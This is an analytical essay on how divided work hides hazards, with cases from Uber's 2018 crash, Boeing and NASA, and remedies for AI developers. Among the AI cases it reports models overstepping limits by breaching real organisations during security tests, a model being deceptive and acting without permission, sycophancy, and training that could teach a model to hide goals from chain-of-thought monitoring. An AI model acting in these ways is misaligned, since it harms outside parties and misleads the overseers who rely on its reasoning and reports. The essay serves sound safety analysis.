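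Teams at an AI company may also share code and data that separate firms would hold in an aircraft programme. OpenAI could search the training examples for GPT-5.5 and audit rewards across many datasets, while NASA's navigators had no comparable access to Lockheed Martin's software. Shared access makes problems harder to conceal and faster to investigate, but it does little to make anyone look for them. One of Nahar and Lewis's interviewees worked with shared data that could have 10,000 features, and said that nobody could keep track of them.

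The lack of a fixed specification makes AI development less exposed in one way and more exposed in another. Some of Pratt & Whitney's engine teams trusted an incomplete requirements document. People with no such document can't make that mistake, and may have to talk to one another. But an engineer who finds a part that breaks its specification, as the orbiter's software did, has clear grounds to demand a correction. A safety researcher who finds that a model has become slightly more deceptive after a coding update may have no agreed limit to point to, and would then have to persuade the coding team that the change matters.

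## What do documented failures at AI developers show?

Divided work seldom fully explains the well-documented failures at AI developers in which nobody noticed a hazard or managers set aside a warning. It best explains what went wrong in a set of security tests that came to light in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and an outside testing firm had misunderstood each other, and the test machines could reach the internet. In other cases, managers heard a warning and went ahead, nobody knew the crucial fact, or it is unclear from the published account who knew it.

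Most of these accounts come from the companies themselves, which decide what failures to disclose and how to describe them. The companies also tend to write that "we" made a change or missed a sign, and a reader can't tell whether "we" means one team or several. The main exception is the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, which independent investigators examined.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

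On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added an experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Software from 2018 shows little about today's automated cars, but the investigators had the car's data, video from inside it and interviews with staff, which is more than outsiders have for any of the later cases.

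The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". It used an object's earlier positions and the usual behaviour of that type of object to predict where it would go, but discarded the earlier positions each time the classification changed. It also treated anything in the "other" category as stationary.

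| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
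| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber later simulated the crash with software that kept an object's earlier positions and allowed for such crossings. In the simulation, the car began braking more than 4 seconds before the point of impact and did not hit her.

In the real crash, the system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

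Avoiding the woman already required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard when doing so would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. When the one-second wait ended, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

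### The protections Uber had removed

The Volvo came with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its braking system with 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

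Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, after fitting a tablet that simplified the recording. This allowed it to test more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

These decisions resemble the ones that used up the safety margin of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Having either a second person watching the road or automatic emergency braking makes the lack of the other less dangerous. The NTSB similarly concluded that removing the second operator mattered more because Uber's technical choices had already weakened other protections.

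The decision-makers on the ferry, though, did not know how their choices affected one another, and there is little evidence of such ignorance at Uber. The people who trained the operators knew that pedestrians cross in the middle of a block, because the training included motorised dummies that did so. The software designers needed to account for this, and they would have known it without being told. Its omission from the software more likely came from a decision about what the software should handle than from the designers' ignorance. Uber also knew that the Volvo's emergency braking was off, because it had chosen to switch it off.

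Uber had no one whose main job was to add up the risks. Its Advanced Technologies Group had more than 1,000 employees in five places but no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. This is close to the coordination neglect that Heath and Staudenmayer describe.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's actions and weak state oversight as contributing causes. The statement does not mention divided engineering teams or a deadline. Fragmentation may have contributed, but the three-part test requires a fact that one group had and another lacked, and this case has no clear example. The conflict between the two braking systems was a known interface problem that Uber had chosen to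 avoid. Uber and Volvo made the systems work together within nine months of the crash.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for people's mental health.

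OpenAI often develops many small adjustments to a model's training, tests each one separately and then combines them. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

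An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.4 points. An engineer who tests any one change finds the honest answer still ahead by 0.6, and two changes together leave it ahead by 0.2. With all three, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.2. OpenAI published no such figures, so outsiders can't work out how much each change contributed.

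OpenAI tested the combination when it evaluated the finished model before launch. Boeing, by contrast, never ran the segments of the mission together before Starliner's first flight. OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the model seemed to like it.

But OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of ratings. Training and the trial therefore both favored answers that people approved of, so a flattering model could do well in both.

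None of the pre-launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as people's emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that research part of the release process. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and for invented facts served mainly to track progress.

This part of the case fits the three-part test fairly well. Researchers were studying closely related behaviour, the people reviewing the launch needed a way to detect it, and the boundary lay between research and release. The fit is imperfect because OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the reviewers may have known about it and still had no test for it.

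Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company weighed their doubts against the good results and launched the model anyway. It later called this "the wrong call". The testers' warning was much vaguer than the one Thiokol's engineers gave before Challenger's last launch, and some testers were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. With favourable data and only a vague complaint, managers were not obviously reckless to go ahead, although the complaint turned out to be a better guide than the data.

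OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and that night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. The quick withdrawal reduced the number of harmful conversations, but OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people the update had affected. It also didn't mention a deadline, so the case is not evidence about schedule pressure.

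### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the software and machines that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusually full technical detail.

The first fault appeared on 5 August, when about 0.8 per cent of requests to a model called Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers shared requests among servers unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. Two days later, the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one request misdirected.

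Meanwhile, a wrong setting on 25 August caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear occasionally in answers to English questions.

A workaround for a different fault had hidden the remaining one for months. A language model produces text by calculating how likely each possible next word is and then choosing one. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a fault they hadn't known about in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, which sometimes gave completely wrong results.

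Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not investigate until late in the month. Each fault caused different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints did not point to one cause. The company's regular evaluations did not reveal the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Small faults are also hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a model normally answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, and engineers test it on 1,000 questions. Its score will typically vary by about 1.3 percentage points between tests. A fault that made 0.8 per cent of requests fail completely would lower the average score by only about 0.6 points.

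Some of this looks like the scattered information that Turner found in disaster inquiries. Whoever was studying the complaints needed to know what had changed in the distribution of requests and when, and whoever made the change knew. Anthropic says that it had no clear way to connect the complaints with each of its recent changes, and didn't immediately link the rise in complaints on 29 August to the change made that day. But it doesn't say whether different teams were involved, and the investigators may have known about the change and thought it irrelevant. The account is therefore consistent with scattered information but doesn't establish it.

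Anthropic's privacy rules limited when its engineers could read users' conversations, which contained the evidence of the failure. The company had set these limits deliberately to protect users, and removing them would have had a serious downside of its own.

The hidden fault doesn't meet the three-part test, because nobody knew about it until the workaround was gone. It was a technical error that a sensible repair exposed. The account also concerns poor answers, not injuries, so its relevance to safety is indirect. The same evaluations might also have missed a fault that made Claude slightly more dangerous instead of slightly less capable.

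### Graders that could see the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can read this text, called the chain of thought (CoT), for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It is good evidence only if training doesn't reward or punish what the model writes there. A model penalized for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to leave out the plan and still cheat.

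During reinforcement learning (RL), the part of post-training that uses rewards, a program called a grader scores each of the model's attempts at a task. The grader is often another language model. The developer has to hide the model's reasoning from the grader to keep that reasoning informative.

Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning in about 8 per cent of the training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research that draws on Anthropic's own disclosures. The same error had gone unnoticed in two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had affected less than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6. Graders had also seen the reasoning of a still earlier model, Opus 4, apparently because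 Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to prevent this.

The Redwood post suggests that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that each could make the mistake independently, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. This would be a good example of fragmentation, but the post describes the explanation as wild speculation. A reader's comment on the post quotes Anthropic as saying that the error occurred in only three areas: using a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and technology tasks. Separate groups could have produced that pattern, but so could one piece of faulty code shared by all three areas.

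As Redwood describes them, the disclosures don't indicate that anyone at Anthropic knew about the 8 per cent error while it was happening. If nobody did, it was a technical mistake that lasted because nobody looked for it. The Opus 4 case differs because people who write graders can't follow a rule that the company hasn't settled.

Checking for the larger error would have taken little work. Redwood estimates that reviewing 100 random samples would probably have revealed it, provided that the checker knew to look for exposed reasoning. If 8 per cent of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random samples contain no fault is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error would have been much harder to find. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, a check of 100 samples would miss it 99 times out of 100, and a checker would need about 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of finding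 it.

Redwood thinks one person could have set up a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks. It is hard to believe that Anthropic could not spare that time, so low priority is a better explanation for the errors than a lack of staff time. Redwood notes that Anthropic's arguments that its models were safe did not rely heavily on the chain of thought, and it doesn't regard these errors as typical of the company's safety work. But it expects similar mistakes to become more likely as companies hand over more of their development to AI.

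In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping graders from seeing its models' reasoning. OpenAI then disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of some of its recent models too. It found these errors by scanning earlier training with a system it had built to detect them automatically. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

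Two companies with different staff made the same mistake, which suggests that it is easy to make and not caused by something specific to Anthropic. The timing also shows how little outsiders can learn about a company's training until the company looks for errors and publishes what it finds.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and a measure of how much the reasoning revealed stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood's reviewer said this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about the models. He still saw a roughly 3 per cent chance that the training had taught them to leave worrying goals out of their reasoning. If it had, later models that learned from their output might have picked up the same habit.

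The reviewer also considered how much a reader should trust a company's account that leaves out some of the evidence. OpenAI's conclusion looks very reasonable if the missing details favour the company, somewhat weaker if the reader disregards every claim that lacks published evidence, and not at all convincing if the reader suspects selective reporting. OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions, so this account received more outside scrutiny than OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update or Anthropic's explanation of its three faults.

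### Security tests that reached real organisations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. The earliest incidents dated from April. In each test, a model looked for a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that the models could reach the public internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

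Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the machines were online. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the data, as the company explains in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the connection until July.

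The design of the tests created an interaction hazard. The instructions set no limits, and in one exercise the fictional target had the same name as a real company's internet domain. Both would have been harmless on a sealed network, where the model could find only simulated targets. But the machines were online, so a real company became a possible target. Anyone who checked the instructions without checking the network would have found nothing wrong.

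It isn't clear who was responsible for isolating the machines. Irregular conducted the exercises in its own test environment, which suggests that it controlled the connection. Anthropic wrote the instructions, which depended on the machines being offline. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone" (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Hamit, 2026). It thereby promises to do the work but does not say which company had agreed to keep the machines offline. Reuters and Hamit report Anthropic's version and do not quote Irregular, which might describe the misunderstanding differently.

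The case fails a strict reading of the three-part test, because Anthropic says nobody knew the machines were online. But each company had part of what it needed to see the danger: Anthropic knew that its tests relied on isolation, and Irregular was well placed to check whether the machines were isolated. The boundary between them is also clearer than in the other cases, because a misunderstanding requires two parties. Fragmentation is therefore the best explanation for the open connection, though this conclusion relies on one company's account.

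As with the Mars Climate Orbiter, the fault arose in one organisation and its symptoms appeared at another. Anthropic had records of the test sessions, and those from April already contained signs of the problem. Anthropic began reviewing the records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a security test. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

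The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. Someone who read 1,000 records at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the six. Occasional spot checks were therefore unlikely to find them, but a search for internet access worked almost at once. Anthropic could have run that search earlier if anyone had doubted that the machines were offline.

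Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, except for one organisation that it was still trying to reach when it made its announcement. According to Hamit, the two it had reached had not detected the activity. They depended on Anthropic to tell them, and Anthropic itself had not known about the incidents for about three months.

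At first, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than to a fault in the models' values, because the tests had given the models false information. In a later assessment, it also blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. The misunderstanding with Irregular explains why the models could reach real organisations, but better communication would not have corrected the models' behaviour.

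## What restores a view of the whole, and at what cost?

Engineers can regain a view of the whole system by analysing it as one thing, revisiting that analysis when the design changes, giving somebody authority over the result and testing the finished product. Most of the earlier failures would have been easier to catch with at least one of these measures, but hardly anyone has measured how well they work, and all of them take time. Many of the measures at AI companies date only from the second half of 2026, and some have been promised but not yet carried out.

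### STPA: looking for unsafe control

Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into parts, asks how each could fail and then combines the answers. Leveson and Thomas argue in *STPA Handbook* (2018) that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together. Their alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask how the people and machines that keep a system within safe limits could do the wrong thing, even if nothing breaks. The electric bus from the earlier sections can illustrate the four steps of STPA.

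Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or the destruction of the bus. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Here the hazard is that the bus gets hot enough to ignite while charging. The handbook advises against naming a part at this stage, because naming a hazard "the temperature sensor fails" would focus everyone on a single cause.

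Next they draw the control structure. The charger is a controller that can supply or cut the current, and the battery's temperature readings are its feedback. The charger also has a process model, which represents the battery's present state. The drawing alone may expose a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same part, as the two braking systems in Uber's test car could.

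In the third step, analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways, which the table shows for the command to cut the current.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example on the bus |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when safety requires it | The charger keeps supplying a battery that is about to ignite |
| The controller gives it when it does harm | The charger cuts a supply that also runs the cooling pump |
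| It comes too early or too late | The charger cuts the current after the cells have passed 72°C |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The charger restores the current before the battery has cooled |

The last step is to explain how each of these could happen. The charger might act too late because its latest temperature reading is out of date. The last report was 60°C, and the next is 10 seconds away. If *L* is the temperature limit, *r* the heating rate, *T* the time between reports and *R* the charger's reaction time, the battery can reach *L* + *r*(*T* + *R*). With the original figures, that is 60 + 1 × (10 + 5), or 75°C.

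The safety requirement is therefore that *L* + *r*(*T* + *R*) stays below 72. The battery team sets *r* and *T*, and the charger team sets *L* and *R*, so neither could have written this requirement alone. With it, each team can see which of its later changes matter to the other.

Leveson and Thomas say in their handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, and cost much less. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. That is a good test, but Leveson and Thomas give no figures in their summary, and they helped develop the method.

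The main practical objection to STPA is the skill it requires. Thomas (2024) says in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor. STPA also doesn't produce the probabilities that the FAA's severity scale requires. Leveson and Thomas think such figures mean little for software and people, which don't fail at random, but an aircraft manufacturer still has to supply them. The analysts also still need the battery team to tell them how fast the pack heats up.

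### Component fault trees: keeping the teams but joining their analyses

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. A component fault tree splits this diagram into one small tree for each component and joins the trees at the components' interfaces. Each team can maintain its own tree, as long as it states which failures can pass into and out of its component.

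Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, describe two anonymised industrial systems that engineers analysed in this way. One was a display that combined GPS with other sensor data. If the team that processes the data finds that a wrong signal from a neighbouring component would produce a wrong display, it asks the team responsible for that component what could cause such a signal. That team has to find out, even if it has never considered the possibility. The teams continue to question each other until every question has an answer.

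This suits a company that can't or won't reorganise. But the trees are built from interfaces and failures that people have already identified. On the bus, the charger team would find the hazard if it asked what could make a temperature reading too old. It would probably miss the hazard if it asked only about missing or incorrect readings, because a 10-second-old reading meets the specification. Engineers using STPA are more likely to consider timing, but the method needs people who can look at both parts.

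Höfig and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary fault trees, and they concede that it is hard to prove one modelling technique better than another. Authorities may also want a single conventional tree at the end of the process, and the one Höfig's team generated from the small trees was logically correct but hard to understand.

### Rules that reopen an analysis

Neither method would have helped with MCAS if Boeing had stopped updating the results at Revision C. Congress addressed this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The act directed the FAA to write rules requiring manufacturers to update a safety assessment after each significant design change and to assume realistic pilot reaction times. It also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can change an airliner's flight path without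 a command from the crew.

Two FAA rules from 2024 are now in force. The one on system safety assessments, which took effect that September, sets common criteria for analysing failures across an airliner's systems, with particular emphasis on failures that stay hidden until a second one occurs. It applies to new applications for approval, so manufacturers don't have to reanalyse aircraft already in service.

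The other rule took effect in May 2024 and requires aircraft manufacturers, charter airlines and some other companies to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. A company must look for hazards whenever it introduces or revises a system. If it finds one that another company is better placed to fix, it must tell that company. This duty directly addresses interfaces, but some operators have until May 2027 to comply.

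It is too early to say whether these rules prevent accidents, because manufacturers rarely bring out new airliners. Boeing's voluntary safety management system did not prevent a panel from blowing out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. The aircraft had left the factory without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The following month, an expert panel that the 2020 act had called for reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. It also found that Boeing's procedures did not ensure that all employees understood their role in the safety management system.

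Reopening rules also depend on someone recognising that a change is significant, and Boeing failed to recognise this with MCAS. Under the 2020 act, the FAA makes that judgement, but it still needs the manufacturer to describe the change properly.

### Somebody with authority over the whole

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. The accident board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority with control over technical requirements and all waivers of them. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost.

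NASA first gave these powers to its chief engineer and later divided them among three lines of authority for engineering, safety and medical matters. An engineer who disagrees with a programme manager can appeal up one of these lines, as far as the head of the agency.

The shuttle flight of July 2006 was an early test. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to approve the launch because of a risk from foam. Administrator Michael Griffin heard their reasons and launched anyway. The two men did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. The safe flight doesn't prove Griffin was right, but their objection did reach the person in charge, unlike the one from Thiokol's engineers in 1986.

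Technical authority helped Starliner less. NASA had technical authorities throughout the programme and still flew a crew on a spacecraft whose thrusters it did not fully understand. The contract limited what NASA's engineers could demand from Boeing, and several groups had overlapping powers. A technical authority can't rule on a hazard that nobody has analysed, and it can become less effective if it is unclear who has the final word.

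Critics also worry that a central safety team will become another silo. A systems engineer told Martelaro and colleagues that coworkers might withhold details from such a team. Even Pratt & Whitney's well-connected integration teams did not prevent two major setbacks on its engine. A central safety team probably works best if its members sit in on design work early, but that makes them less independent, so a company has to balance early involvement against independence.

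Authority also doesn't help if the people who hold it ignore warnings. The New York Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked other organisations in 2026. The employees were worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and the executives reportedly ignored them. If so, a better flow of information would not have helped, because the executives already had the information.

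### Testing the whole and talking across interfaces

An end-to-end test can reveal a hazard that nobody has predicted, such as Starliner's clock error. But testing takes far too long for rare hazards. To be 95 per cent confident that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours of flight without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

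Somebody must also be willing to act on a test's result. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that tests had shown the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In 2025, OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. The later decision shows that a test of the finished model can stop a launch, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI had become more cautious, because the evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra was stronger.

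Direct contact between teams takes less effort, and once the Mars Climate Orbiter teams spoke, they quickly found the unit error. But if 30 teams each met every other team for an hour a month, each team would spend 29 hours a month in meetings. Comparing technical dependencies with the conversations teams already have, as was done at Pratt & Whitney, can narrow the list of meetings. Teams then have to talk again when something changes, since a meeting held before the battery cells changed would not have told the charger team about the new ones.

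### Safety cases for training AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Whoever writes a safety case has to set out the whole argument in one place, which makes gaps easier to notice, but nobody at Boeing had to do this for MCAS.

AI developers are now applying safety cases to training as well as release, because models have caused harm before release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

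*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* is 卜's Chinese summary of the review procedure in OpenAI's post. Somebody from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run. As its equivalent of a rule that reopens an analysis, the company starts a plan to pause all affected runs if new evidence, such as a newly found security flaw, might invalidate the case.

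Some of the leaders with a veto are also responsible for research progress, whereas the Columbia board wanted an authority with no stake in the schedule. The guidelines are also narrower than their title may suggest. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out the use of models inside the company and by customers. They do tell developers to hide a model's reasoning from automated graders, the rule that both OpenAI and Anthropic had accidentally broken.

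OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage, and that these requirements slowed its releases. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and many other tasks had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure machines. Closer monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it covered.

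Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A pause gives engineers time to look for hazards, but somebody still has to decide what to look for and who should look.

The strongest objection to safety cases is that writing one can replace thinking. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Several organisations had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that it had missed the dangers that caused the crash and had become a paperwork exercise, because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible way to address this problem if its writer has enough time, information and job security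 to raise unwelcome objections.

### Outsiders inside the company, and the law

An outside evaluator can question several teams without belonging to any of them. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four such evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers. They will examine, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers.

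OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for something to be removed just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Each of the four organisations also has its own focus, so unless somebody combines their findings, the outside review will have the same kind of divisions it was meant to look across.

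A dispute in October shows how awkward contact with outside evaluators can be. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the company accused them of passing sensitive information to people including an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. The researchers said they had acted within their roles. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising concerns, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but employees may now be less sure what they can tell an evaluator.

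The law requires less than the companies have promised. California's frontier AI act requires large developers to publish a safety framework but not to hire an outside auditor. The European Union's rules are closer to the aviation rules that reopen an aircraft's safety analysis. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI must revise its safety reports if post-training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety rules in the United States.

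| Measure | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety cases for OpenAI's training runs | In use, according to OpenAI, as a company policy it can change |
| Outside evaluators at OpenAI | Contracts signed for a first phase |
| Evaluators with the same access as employees | Sam Altman promised this in September, but thezvi argues that the contracts fall short of it |
| An external auditor under the White House accord of September 2026 | A voluntary commitment, which OpenAI says its evaluators fulfil |
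| A joint standards body for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned for early 2027 |
| Published safety frameworks in California | Required by law since January 2026 |
| Mandatory national safety rules in the United States | A proposal |

### Do extra safeguards add danger?

Perrow's objection applies to most of these remedies, because each adds something that can go wrong. Leveson and Thomas give an example from 2013, when an airliner's battery malfunctioned. A safety system should have opened valves to carry the smoke away from the cabin, but the malfunction had also cut power to the valves.

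Safeguards that share a weakness can give false confidence. Suppose three safeguards each miss one hazard in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one hazard in 1,000. But if a common fault disables all of them 1 per cent of the time, they will all miss about one in 90. OpenAI's November post describes several layers of protection, each meant to help if another fails. Reviewers of such a system have to check what the layers have in common as well as how good each one is.

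Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a more hopeful conclusion than Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company, which had avoided disaster although their work was complex and dangerous, and called them high-reliability organisations. Later researchers attributed such records partly to staff who treat small errors as signs of a wider problem, distrust simple explanations and, in an emergency, let the person with the most relevant knowledge take charge, regardless of rank.

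These studies covered organisations chosen for their success, which is the opposite of the bias in accident reports. Other organisations may have had the same habits and still suffered a disaster. If Dulac and colleagues are right, much of air traffic control's safety record also comes from deliberately loose coupling, which supports Perrow's point. The political scientist Scott Sagan later tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found a series of close calls that fitted Perrow's better.

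Design work also lacks quick feedback, an important condition for these habits. A controller or a carrier's deck crew learns within seconds or minutes whether a decision was good. The engineers who gave MCAS more power in 2016 waited more than two years to find out. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned in 2026, wants AI companies to have the layered protections of nuclear plants and busy airports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He blames the companies' culture more than any missing rule. AI developers get faster feedback than aircraft designers, at least on common faults, so they may be better able to learn such habits.

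### Letting AI look for hazards

AI can read more documents than any safety engineer, so it is an attractive way to search across teams, as OpenAI did when it scanned its past training for exposed reasoning. But engineers may stop looking for anything the AI has left out. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) calls this narrowing of attention a shadow and uses a mathematical model to estimate its effect.

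In the model, Siddique assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and an AI finds 65 per cent. In the most common arrangement, the AI writes a list and the engineer reviews it. For this arrangement, Siddique assumes that the list leaves only 80 per cent of the possible hazards in view, that the engineer spends 30 per cent of the effort looking for new ones and keeps 70 per cent of those found, and that managers cut the available time to 60 per cent. Multiplying 85 per cent by these four figures means the engineer finds less than 9 per cent of the hazards the AI missed. Together they find 68 per cent of all the hazards, fewer than the engineer would find alone.

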